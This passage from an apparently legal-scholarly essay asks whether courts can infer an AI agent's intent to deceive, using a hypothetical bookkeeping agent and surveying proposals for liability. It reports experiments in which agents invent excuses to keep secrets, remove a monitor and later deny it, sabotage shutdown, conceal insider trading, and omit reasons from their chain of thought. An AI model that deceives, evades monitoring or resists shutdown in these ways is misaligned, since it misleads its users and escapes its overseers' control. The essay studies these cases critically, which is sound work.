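A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the courts' assumption. A colleague named George asks Alice for help at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposes a first meeting at the same hour, his only free slot. Accepting George's request gives Alice's agent a respectable excuse for declining Bob's. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs, presenting the appointment with George as fixed. When the experimenters removed Alice's objection to Bob and changed nothing else, the agents usually offered to move George's appointment.

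The deleted invoice case lacked this comparison. The agents treated the appointment as immovable only when there was a secret to protect, so the excuse is evidence of what they were doing. The experiment is limited to a single scenario with ten runs per model, and the experimenters deliberately removed the easy alternatives. They do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere. But the experiment shows that the first assumption can hold for an AI agent, and that someone has to test whether it does.

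### Did the agent know what it was hiding?

A court would have better evidence of an agent's knowledge than of a person's in one respect, because the log lists every file the agent opened, in order. Taraz and colleagues relied on such logs when they labelled a claim as false only if something the agent had already read contradicted it. A lawyer could likewise show that the bookkeeping agent had opened the bank statement, which listed both payments, before it wrote its report.

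It is harder to establish whether the agent used what it had read. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was untrue or that they could not verify it. The other 21 had read the contradicting fact, but nothing in their reasoning connected it with the claim. If a person contradicts a letter they read the day before, jurors have a sense of how likely it is that the person forgot it, but they have no similar sense of how likely a language model is to overlook a sentence in its input.

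Intent to conceal is even harder to infer from an omission. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which a model, acting as assistant to a fictional maker of electric vehicles, wrote favourable comments about the company on request. During an audit it was supposed to report any unethical requests, but it didn't mention this one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception. But the model may never have classed the request as unethical, in which case it had nothing to report. The bookkeeping agent may likewise have said nothing about the second payment because it had classed it as a software error.

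What a model appears to believe can also depend on its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. They contrast this with the MASK scenarios, where telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself, making "I am Qwen" an honest answer in that setting. Similarly, if the accountancy firm's instructions warned that the software often creates duplicates, the agent might treat the second payment as a duplicate while following them, but correctly count two payments when a lawyer shows it the bank statement a year later. The later answer would be poor evidence of what the agent believed when it deleted the entry.

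The evidence from the OpenAI denial is fairly strong on this point. The agent had considered whether to keep the monitor and then removed it, which is more than prosecutors can show about many defendants. But considering the monitor at one step does not prove that the agent was still keeping track of it when it wrote the denial.

### Do its aims last?

The signs against Pierce reinforced one another because he had a single lasting aim. *Lessons from a Chimp* doubts that language models have aims of that kind, since a prompt can give them almost any character. It compares them to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he will behave offstage.

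The results in *Trilemma* partly support this. Every agent running on Kimi K3 misled the others in the main experiment, yet Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse about George. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment but used the excuse in 8 of 10, although the stricter secrecy instruction in the excuse experiment may explain part of the change. A court that expected either model to behave well in one experiment because it had behaved well in the other would have been wrong.

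Small changes in wording also had large effects. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents revealed the objection to Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under the strictest. The share that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. Alice's feelings about Bob were the same throughout. If an agent's honesty depends this much on one line of its instructions, its record under one set of instructions, good or bad, is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

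Within a single task, though, an AI system's aims can be stable enough to support an inference of intent. The agents in *Trilemma* kept trying to avoid Bob through half an hour of questioning, several refused coin tosses and an appeal to the manager. That degree of stability may be sufficient for a fraud case about one month's ledger.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

*Lessons from a Chimp* takes its title from an earlier failure to rule out simpler explanations for behaviour. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which delighted the press. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sentence, sixteen signs about wanting an orange, looked more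 like signing until he got the orange than like grammar.

The paper finds the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and unwarranted talk of what models want and know. Its best-known example is GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. Accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a thought experiment, a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that a different one is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them, but the same wavering between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown would make headlines.

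The team does not deny that AI systems could scheme, and says it wants better evidence because the danger may be real. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and one call isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, one deletion isn't enough to establish that an AI agent meant to conceal something. The story of Nim also suggests looking for an innocent explanation in what the people around the agent told it to do.

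Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a trained habit such as finishing the task, or a real internal goal. For example, some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and researchers took this as a sign of self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

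They propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as misleading people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and requires researchers to change something and test rival explanations. On this view, claims about intent need causal evidence, and most studies that make them have only behavioural evidence. The owner who finds a deletion in the log also has only behavioural evidence. OpenAI's reports of further agents that launched software with monitoring switched off add more of it, but both of the company's hypotheses predict such cases.

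Taraz and colleagues cite both critiques and defend their use of words like "deceive" and "goal". They appeal to the intentional stance, arguing that attributing a goal to an agent halfway through a run makes the rest of the run much easier to predict. They "make no claim about the mental states" that such language would imply in a human. They also define deception without reference to intent, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief, where "systematic" means only that the behavior is directed at a goal and isn't random.

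The defence works for the goal of avoiding Bob, which explains nearly everything the agents did. It is weaker for the further claim that they aimed to make someone else believe something false. If an agent's goal is the second task and it has been told to keep a secret, it will say whatever serves both ends, and the false belief may be a by-product. Taraz and colleagues concede that it is often difficult to establish whether an agent did something intentionally at a given moment, which is what has to be established under fraud law.

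Some researchers object that waiting for causal evidence is reckless when the possible harm is catastrophic, and point out how long the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay action. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and incident reports. People may act on uncertain evidence so long as they don't describe it as settled. The accountancy firm can therefore switch its agent off the day it finds the deletion. It needs stronger evidence to call the deletion fraud, because that is a damaging claim about what the agent did, not just a precaution.

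### Running the agent again

A court can come close to repeating the end of the month with an agent, though not with a human bookkeeper, if somebody kept the model, its instructions and the ledger. An expert could restore all three and run the agent a thousand times to see how often it deletes the entry. This would replace the guesses of 0.05 or 0.4 with a measurement.

The useful runs change only one thing, as in the behavioural test from Ward and colleagues. The expert could tell the agent that the owner will never look at the ledger, or supply a bank statement showing that the money went out only once. If the agent deletes the entry in 55% of runs when the owner will look and in 5% when he won't, the owner's reaction is driving the deletion. If the figures are 55% and 52%, the agent is tidying the ledger. Such tests measure functional intent, which depends on the role an outcome plays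 in producing behaviour and involves no claim about experience.

Intermediate results are harder to use. Suppose the agent deletes 50% of the time when the owner will look and 30% of the time when he won't, and that the prospect of his looking never discourages a deletion. Then out of every 50 deletions made when he will look, 30 would have happened anyway and 20 happened because he would look. The chance that this particular deletion was one of the 20 is 0.4, which is short of the civil standard of proof. The court would know that the agent tends to hide things, but not whether it was doing so in the case of the $4,000.

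The agent may also notice that it is being tested. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was likely to have written the MASK prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. Some of the models in *Trilemma* showed similar suspicions but still deceived. When a study uses a second model to grade the answers, the results can also depend on the grader. Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of answers under different settings and got rates of misaligned behaviour from 3.7% to 12.9%. The ledger avoids this problem because checking whether an entry is gone doesn't require a grader.

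### Reading its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and this text can look like a confession. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts an experiment in which a model managing a share portfolio traded on an illegal tip and then had to report to its manager. The model wrote, "I can't admit to acting on insider information", and composed a misleading answer. In a human trader's diary, that sentence would be strong evidence of intent to conceal. The paper is more cautious about the model, because the experiment had cast it as a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, and it may have been playing the part.

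Written reasoning can also be incomplete. In other experiments, models changed their answers after seeing a hint, but their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Smith and colleagues accept that today's models usually have to write down a complicated deception to carry it out, but expect this to become less true. Later models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or write it in a form people can't read. Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning may also teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

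*Trilemma* adds a further difficulty, which is that agents can argue away their own doubts. Of the 20 agents that acknowledged a false claim in their reasoning, 18 did this, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent first reasoned that calling her "strong for T2", the second task, would contradict the evidence, but later decided that this was "not a lie". When the experimenters added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf, the number of false claims hardly changed, but among 100 agents the number of unacknowledged ones rose from 9 to 16. The sample is small, but the instruction seems to have removed the agents' doubts rather than their false claims.

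A court applying the *Ivey* test would have to decide which part of the agent's reasoning to believe. If the agent ended by treating the claim as true, perhaps it had no dishonest belief when it spoke. Jurors would have little sympathy for a human defendant who argued this, because they would think he had known the truth all along and had been making excuses to himself. They would be assuming that he stayed aware of the truth while he made those excuses, and nobody has shown that a language model has such lasting awareness.

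If an agent's reasoning contained an explicit plan to mislead the owner, that would be valuable evidence, especially if the agent then carried it out, but the lack of such a plan would prove little. The reasoning may also be unavailable. The makers of the closed models in *Trilemma* did not release the models' raw reasoning, so Taraz and colleagues could not check what those models had acknowledged. A judge with the power to order disclosure might be able to obtain it.

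### Measuring what happens inside

The remaining possibility is to look inside the model. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and classifies them as honest or deceptive. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes on material that was false or sounded deceptive but deceived nobody, such as wrong answers given as part of a game, statements made in the role of a medieval peasant, and a translation of a liar's line from a script. The probes often classified these as deception. They seem to have been responding to the subject of lying, or to falsehood in general, and a probe like that could easily misclassify an agent's discussion of suspicious invoices as deception.

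Better probes may come, but testing them is circular. To test whether a probe detects intentional deception, researchers need examples in which they already know the model intended to deceive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, for the same reasons that make the courts' inference hard. A probe also needs some internal pattern that recurs whenever a model deceives. Human lie detection relies on stress, which often accompanies lying, and models may have nothing comparable.

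Changing a model's internal activations gives more convincing evidence than only reading them. Gupta and colleagues cite work on why models refuse harmful requests, in which researchers removed a pattern of activation that seemed responsible. The refusals disappeared, while the models' general abilities stayed about the same. If removing a pattern that represents what the owner will think stopped the agent's deletions but left the rest of its bookkeeping intact, that would be strong evidence of why the agent made them. Until somebody can do this reliably, repeated runs are the best evidence available. OpenAI is taking this approach with its own agents by building tests of whether they tend to evade monitoring.

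### What jurors would infer

Jurors can reach a view without any of this evidence, perhaps too quickly. In *Can a robot lie?*, Kneer ran an experiment with 399 participants on how people apply the ordinary concept of lying to robots. He asked, among other things, whether they would ascribe an intention to deceive to an artificial agent, and reported that the answer was "a resounding yes".

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, looked at guilt more broadly. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the weather spread the harm or prevented it. The type of agent made no significant difference overall to how wrong participants thought the action was, although the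 researchers had expected them to judge the robot most leniently. Whether Jarvis knew made a large difference, and the outcome made a small one.

On this evidence, people are willing to apply the legal idea of a guilty mind to a robot and to give knowledge its usual weight. But participants were told outright in the story that the robot knew. A juror in the bookkeeping case would have to infer knowledge from a log, and the experiment did not test how well people can do that.

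People may react especially strongly to concealment. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* covers a study of 498 people who each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. They rated a robot that hid one of its own abilities as more deceptive than one that lied about the world or one that pretended to have an ability it lacked. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, they were asked, "Is the robot's behavior deceptive?" That question leaves open whether the robot or its maker was the deceiver, and the researchers asked separately whether anyone else was involved, as a verdict form would also need to do.

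Expert witnesses would not necessarily correct the jurors. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, say that people attribute human traits to technology automatically and unconsciously, even when they have advanced technical expertise. An expert who testified that the agent "tried to cover its tracks" might be reporting an experimental result or only their own reaction. The opposing lawyer should ask how often the same agent deletes entries when there is nothing to cover up. If nobody can answer, the jurors will probably rely on what they know about bookkeepers, and their estimate will be closer to 0.05 than to 0.4.

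## How do legal scholars propose to treat AI conduct that looks intentional?

If nobody at the accountancy firm knew about the deletion, and nobody can establish what the agent was aiming at, the owner has no claim for fraud. To address this, some legal scholars propose that courts presume an intention or assign one as a matter of policy. Others propose looking for human fault in how the system was designed and supervised, or placing legal duties on the agent itself.

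### Presuming an intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue from four premises:

1. AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that people do.
2. Where liability depends on intention, people could therefore escape it by using a program.
3. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.
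4. The law already has two ways of dealing with actors whose intentions are unknown or missing. It ascribes an intention to them, or it applies an objective standard such as reasonable care.

They conclude that the law should use both methods for AI. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the people who design, maintain and use a program should have to act reasonably.

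Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. In American defamation law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model, or to compare the model to a careless journalist. They would treat it as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers had chosen the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. Human users do have intentions, so anyone who wrote a prompt to get damaging material about the politician, whether or not it was true, would have acted with actual malice.

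The argument doesn't really depend on its first premise. If AI programs have intentions that nobody can prove, people can escape liability just as easily by using the programs.

The presumption itself is harder to defend. Ayres and Balkin support it with a tort rule that treats people as having desired a result if they acted knowing it was substantially certain. But that rule depends on knowledge, and what an AI agent knew is as hard to establish as what it wanted. Prosecutors also could not use the presumption against the firm's staff, because *Sandstrom* bars judges from telling jurors to presume a defendant's intent.

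In the bookkeeping case, the presumption would change little. A report that the books balance will foreseeably reassure the owner, so a court would presume that the agent intended to reassure him. But the firm's liability would depend on whether it had taken reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent. If it had, the owner would lose, unless the firm was acting as a fiduciary, bound to put his interests first, and so owed him the highest standard of care. The presumption would matter more if a court attributed the agent's presumed intention to the firm, as it does with an employee's real intention. The firm would then have committed fraud even though everyone there had behaved well. The reasonableness rule for the people behind a program suggests that Ayres and Balkin would not attribute the intention to the firm.

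Ayres and Balkin's proposal would still make some firms worse off for using software. The auditors in *Hochfelder* defeated a securities fraud claim because the brokerage's customers accused them only of negligence. If the auditors had instead used a carelessly designed auditing program, the same accusation could have been enough. A 2023 Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite as similar to their own approach, would have dropped the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. Ayres and Balkin defend treating software differently by arguing that tests of actual intent exist to protect human liberty, which programs do not have.

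### Intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", or ruling out machine intentions because machines have no minds. The charge is a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin would still ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs want people and companies held liable. They mainly disagree about what legal intent is.

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have always used intent for more than describing what is happening in someone's head. In contract law, it determines which agreements are binding. The seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer* said that he had signed away his farm as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. In criminal law, intent determines how much blame someone deserves, and in tort it can widen liability. Courts infer intent, attribute it to companies and sometimes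 invent it. Gervais and Nay therefore conclude that a court faced with an AI system should ask whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the law in question. It might do so for a tort but not for a crime. They reject the idea of machine guilt and would prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems.

They suggest five factors for courts to consider:

- Autonomy and initiative: the system chose its own strategy, and the result was far from what anyone had told it to do.
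- Goal persistence: it kept working towards an objective and adapted when it met obstacles.
- Inducement of reliance: its designers built it in a way that would predictably lead people to trust it.
- Opacity: nobody, including its designers, can explain what it did.
- Deployment context: it worked in a high-risk field such as finance or health care, or with vulnerable people such as children.

Gervais and Nay have a good answer to the objection that finding intent in software makes it a legal person in all but name. They say the finding would apply to one area of law at a time, leave a human or a company responsible, and give the software no rights. They add that keepers are liable for animals they know to be dangerous, regardless of what the animal intended. But this comparison also weakens their position, because if courts can deal with a dog bite without calling it intentional, they may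 be able to deal with software in the same way.

A more serious problem is that the argument confuses how courts prove intent with what intent is. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, but the infection is still a fact about the patient, not a policy choice. The theory fits contracts well but fraud badly. *Lucy* shows that someone can make a contract without meaning to, but nobody can commit fraud that way, since an honest mistake is a defence. Companies are the best counterexample, but courts normally attribute to a company an intent that one of its employees had.

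Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, raise a further difficulty with applying the law of agency to AI. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, and software can't agree to anything. Gervais and Nay could reply that American statutes already bind people to contracts made by their "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed the deal. Those statutes let the law attribute an agreement made by software to its user, but they don't establish the dishonest state of mind that fraud requires.

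### What the experiments support

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that AI systems behave in ways that courts associate with intention. In the first, an agent had to build a server that exchanges data with other programs and checks who is using it. The test environment obstructed the agent with missing software, file-permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings, and varied their order and severity at random.

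In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never repeated a failed command and instead tried something else, such as rewriting the program in another language. It finished the job most often when all four obstacles were present, though Gervais and Nay do not report the completion rates. They attribute the higher rate to the agent having to abandon small repairs and start over.

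The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep costs down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a model contract or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents devised terms that nobody had suggested, and they consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

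The server experiment supports the claim that agents can be persistent, though this agent had a single assigned task and no obvious reason to abandon it. Persistence shows what an agent is working towards, but not whether it also wants the side effects of its methods. A bookkeeping agent that tries one fix after another until the ledger reconciles is persistent whether or not it wants to hide anything. When OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring, the company suggested over-persistence as an innocent explanation, so a court that treated persistence as a sign of intent to conceal would be counting an innocent explanation as evidence of guilt.

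The negotiations bear more directly on deception. An agent told only to keep costs down has no budget ceiling, so it has no basis for claiming one. But human negotiators often make such claims, and a model trained on their words may simply be reproducing them. Gervais and Nay report no comparison with negotiations in which the other side's terms were already fixed. If the agents had stopped inventing ceilings in that case, it would have been evidence that they invented them to influence the other side.

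Both experiments support the autonomy factor, since the agents found strategies that nobody had given them. Neither tested reliance, opacity or context, which depend on users, designers and the setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built the experiments, ran them and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

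The results may be more useful as evidence about the people who use the agents. A firm that knows its negotiating agents invent constraints can't easily call it an accident when they do it again. Gervais and Nay argue that using such agents in high-risk fields without safeguards could therefore be reckless. Recklessness requires actual awareness of a risk, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the firm knew about findings like these.

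The factors mostly favour finding that the bookkeeping agent acted intentionally. The firm gave it a broad instruction, and it chose the deletion itself. The owner relied on its report, nobody can explain what it did, and finance is one of the high-risk fields. If the log also showed that it had tried other fixes first, all five factors would favour intent, and the firm would pay. But none of them distinguishes an agent that was hiding a loss from one that was tidying a ledger. Gervais and Nay could accept this, because they do not claim that the factors reveal a mental state. "Intentional" would then mean only that the firm should bear the loss, and a court could reach that conclusion without accusing anyone of fraud.

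### Reading human fault in the design

Mukherjee and Chang would treat an AI agent as evidence about the people who made and used it, without attributing any intention to the agent itself. They argue that the agent's independence hides these people's choices, but that the choices leave traces a court can order a company to disclose. The goals that people built into the system are evidence of their intent, the risks it could predict are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the software to the people, whereas treating a company as a person can shield the people inside it.

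In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The court would draw a diagram with arrows from the developer and the user to CreatorBot, and from CreatorBot to the other agents. It would then mark each arrow as heavy, moderate or light according to how much that link contributed to the harm.

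Suppose the developer had rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, and the system had logged a warning about infringement before carrying on. The developer's arrow would be heavy, and the user's would be light if the user had only asked for a report. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy.

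Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, gives a reason to doubt this method. People may give an opaque system a general goal without being able to predict how it will pursue it, so its conduct "may tell us nothing" about what they intended. Mukherjee and Chang can partly answer this objection because they also look at design documents and training rewards. But they concede that some new behaviour may not trace back to any design choice. They would find no fault if a reasonable developer would not have identified a risk and none appeared in the system's own predictions.

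That limit is fair to developers, but it could disappear if courts followed another of Mukherjee and Chang's suggestions. They count what a model has learned from its training data as a kind of foresight, so a developer who trains a system on material about known risks cannot claim ignorance of them. A model trained on much of the internet has been trained on descriptions of almost every kind of wrongdoing, including false accounting, so on a broad reading its developer could foresee almost any of it. Mukherjee and Chang leave the courts to decide how broadly to apply the idea.

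A lawyer using their method on the owner's behalf would ask for the agent's instructions, its training rewards, its logs and the controls on its delete command. An instruction to remove awkward payments would show that the firm meant to conceal them. Rewarding the agent for ledgers that reconcile, whether or not they are accurate, would suggest that the developer was reckless or negligent. So would letting the agent delete payments without approval, if an approval step would have been easy to add.

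If the log also contained a warning that the money might have gone out twice, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing about a risk that its own system had identified. They think ignoring the warning could amount to wilful blindness. But *Global-Tech* requires a company to believe that something is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and a log that nobody has opened does not prove either. In the case where everyone behaved reasonably, Mukherjee and Chang's method would leave the owner without a claim based on fault.

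### Less supervision, more liability

Bathaee imagines a trading program that learns from share prices, business news and a Twitter account. It makes steady profits, rapidly placing and cancelling orders, and it reposts news articles before and after it trades. Then the price of a share it often trades collapses, the program makes money, and investors sue over phantom orders and false statements in the posts. The designer can't explain how the posts fit into the program's strategy, so the investors will struggle to prove scienter.

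The argument from this example is that intent tests depend on knowing what someone foresaw or why they acted. An opaque system may reveal neither, and nobody can cross-examine it. Since the law requires intent for many of the most serious kinds of liability, the worst conduct could escape punishment when software carries it out. Bathaee would therefore relax the requirement as a system becomes less transparent and less closely supervised:

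- If the system is transparent and a person supervises it, the ordinary tests of intent apply.
- If it is opaque but supervised, relying on it without understanding it can be evidence of the supervisor's intent.
- If it is transparent but works alone, negligence in testing or using it is enough for liability.
- If it is opaque and works alone, its maker or user bears the risk, and the court may ask only whether it was reasonable to use it at all.

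The rule for opaque systems that work alone comes close to strict liability. Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general solution because people can't take precautions against harm they can't foresee, or insure against it sensibly. Bathaee accepts something equivalent in dangerous settings, such as medical procedures and closely connected markets, and would otherwise ask whether the maker or user was negligent. But a firm that can't predict what its agent will do can still take precautions by restricting what the agent can do, for instance by removing the delete command.

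Bathaee wrote before language-model agents existed. The article's worst case is a "strong" black box, which nobody can analyse even by studying its outputs afterwards. The bookkeeping agent is probably a "weak" black box, which people can probe to learn roughly what influences its decisions. It leaves a log, and an expert can rerun the agent with one fact changed. By the article's reasoning, tests of intent may still work to some extent for such a system, so a court should examine those reruns before relaxing the tests.

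If the runs were inconclusive, the accountancy firm would be in a weak position, because its agent works alone for a month at a time and nobody can explain the deletion. On Bathaee's scale, the owner could win a claim that now requires intent by proving that the firm was careless to let the agent delete payments unsupervised. If the partner had checked the agent's work without understanding it, her blind reliance might count as evidence of scienter. Courts should be wary of that inference, because trusting a tool that has always seemed to work is different from suspecting a problem and choosing not to investigate.

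### Duties for the agent itself

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties about as broad as people's. They expect agents as capable as human experts to be able to use a computer to do many things that would be illegal if a person did them. Making people pay for the harm afterwards is sometimes a weak safeguard, especially in government, because officials and the state often have legal immunity. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into code for machines to follow them, but current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law should require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for want them to. They intend this requirement to complement those people's liability.

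Many laws forbid an act only if someone does it with a particular state of mind, so the proposal to give software legal duties has to address AI mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this issue together with the objection that such duties anthropomorphise software. But creating a duty does not produce the missing evidence of intent. A court deciding whether the bookkeeping agent had broken a law against intentional deception would have the same log and the same difficulty interpreting it.

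The proposal is easier to apply to duties with no mental element. A law could require bookkeeping agents to report every payment and forbid them to delete payment records. Inspectors could then test an agent before anyone used it, without deciding what it intended. A duty to report would also cover the version of the example where the agent leaves both entries in place and says nothing. At present, that silence matters only if a person or company had a duty to speak.

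Building such agents may be difficult. In the simulated company where agents helped employees avoid a colleague, telling the agents never to lie hardly reduced the number of false claims. O'Keefe and colleagues want to go further than an instruction and make obedience to the law one of an agent's basic motivations. Their proposal is mainly meant for high-stakes work by agents that match human experts, although they accept that a lower threshold would probably suit the law better. Even under a perfectly enforceable duty, the owner could not recover his $4,000 from the agent, which has no money, so he would still have to sue the firm or the developer.

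### Whose intent, on what evidence, and who pays

| Proposal | Whose intent is attributed? | On what evidence? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The program's, by presumption. The people behind it are judged by their care. | The foreseeable consequences of the program's actions, and whether people designed and used it reasonably | Designers, suppliers and users who fell below the required standard |
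| Gervais and Nay | The system's conduct counts as intentional, for one area of law at a time. | Autonomy, persistence, reliance, opacity and context | The people and companies behind the system, according to their roles |
| Operational Agency, from Mukherjee and Chang | The developer's, the deployer's or the user's | The system's built-in goals, the risks it could predict and its safeguards | Each person or company at fault, according to its contribution |
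| Bathaee | The maker's or user's, with less proof of intent required as transparency and supervision decline | How transparent the system was, and how closely people supervised it | The maker or user |
| O’Keefe and colleagues | The agent has the duty, but this does not establish its intent. | Whether the agent's conduct complies with the law | The people and companies behind the agent, under other liability rules |

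## When does the law judge deception by its effect?

Most of the scholars' proposals try to make an intent requirement workable for software, but some laws don't require intent. A shop that advertises the wrong price can break consumer law even if an employee mistyped it. Rules like this use an effect-based test, which depends on whether conduct misled people or was likely to, regardless of what anyone intended. Lawmakers wrote these rules long before AI agents existed, mainly to protect shoppers and investors, and a related rule protects creditors.

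### The American consumer test

US federal law prohibits "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforces the ban. The FTC (1983) drew together decades of cases in a policy statement, and the FTC (2016) restated the same test 33 years later. Conduct is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
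2. The people it is likely to mislead are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

Because the test is whether a claim is likely to mislead, the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It judges the overall impression, so a true statement can be deceptive. The label on Listerine mouthwash read "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact", directly above a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC decided that the combination falsely implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, since many reasonable people read only the headline. An advertiser who makes a factual claim without any evidence for it also deceives, because the claim implies that evidence exists.

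The second condition protects sellers from liability for unreasonable misunderstandings. An American baker who sells Danish pastry does not deceive the few people who may believe that it all comes from Denmark. However, a claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive even if most people understand it correctly. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. For example, terminally ill people may be more likely than others to believe in a cure, while doctors know more than their patients when they read drug advertisements.

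The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, and generally presumes the same about claims concerning cost, safety or whether the product works. For other claims it may need evidence, such as a survey or proof that products with the advertised feature sell for more. It doesn't have to prove actual injury, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline for lawyers.

### Misleading actions and omissions in Europe

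The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, works in a similar way. Article 6, on misleading actions, prohibits traders from giving consumers false information, or presenting true information deceptively, about matters such as the price, the product's main characteristics or the consumer's rights. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, which include leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, hiding it, and providing it too late or in an unintelligible form.

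Both articles apply only if the conduct is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" he would not otherwise have taken, such as buying, paying or cancelling a contract. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, confirmed that false information is not enough without this likely effect. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and judges can decide without a survey how this imaginary person would react.

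The CJEU's *UPC Magyarország* (2015) shows how strict the test is. A Hungarian named Szabó wanted to cancel his cable television on the last day he had paid for, and asked his provider, UPC, when that was. Because of a clerical error, UPC told him 10 February 2011 instead of 10 January. The mistake cost Szabó 5,243 forints, since he paid two providers for the same period. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine, reasoning that UPC had made only one error and had not meant to mislead anyone, and that Szabó could have found the correct date elsewhere.

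The CJEU rejected these arguments. It held that a single mistake affecting a single customer can be a misleading practice, and that the lack of intent was "entirely irrelevant". It didn't matter that Szabó could have looked elsewhere, because the directive assumes that a consumer knows less than the trader. UPC could not have avoided liability by proving that it had been careful, either, because the court had held in an earlier ruling, reported by Out-Law, that a practice can be misleading whether or not the trader met the standards of professional diligence.

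### One securities statute, two answers

Securities law can require intent in one clause and not in the next. The auditors' case, *Hochfelder*, established that investors who claim damages under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the SEC, the US securities regulator, must also prove scienter when it seeks only a court order to stop the conduct.

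Peter Aaron helped manage a New York brokerage. Two salesmen under his supervision told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would have a small car on the market within six weeks. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer called Aaron twice to complain. Aaron promised that the false statements would stop, but all he did was tell one of the salesmen to call the lawyer.

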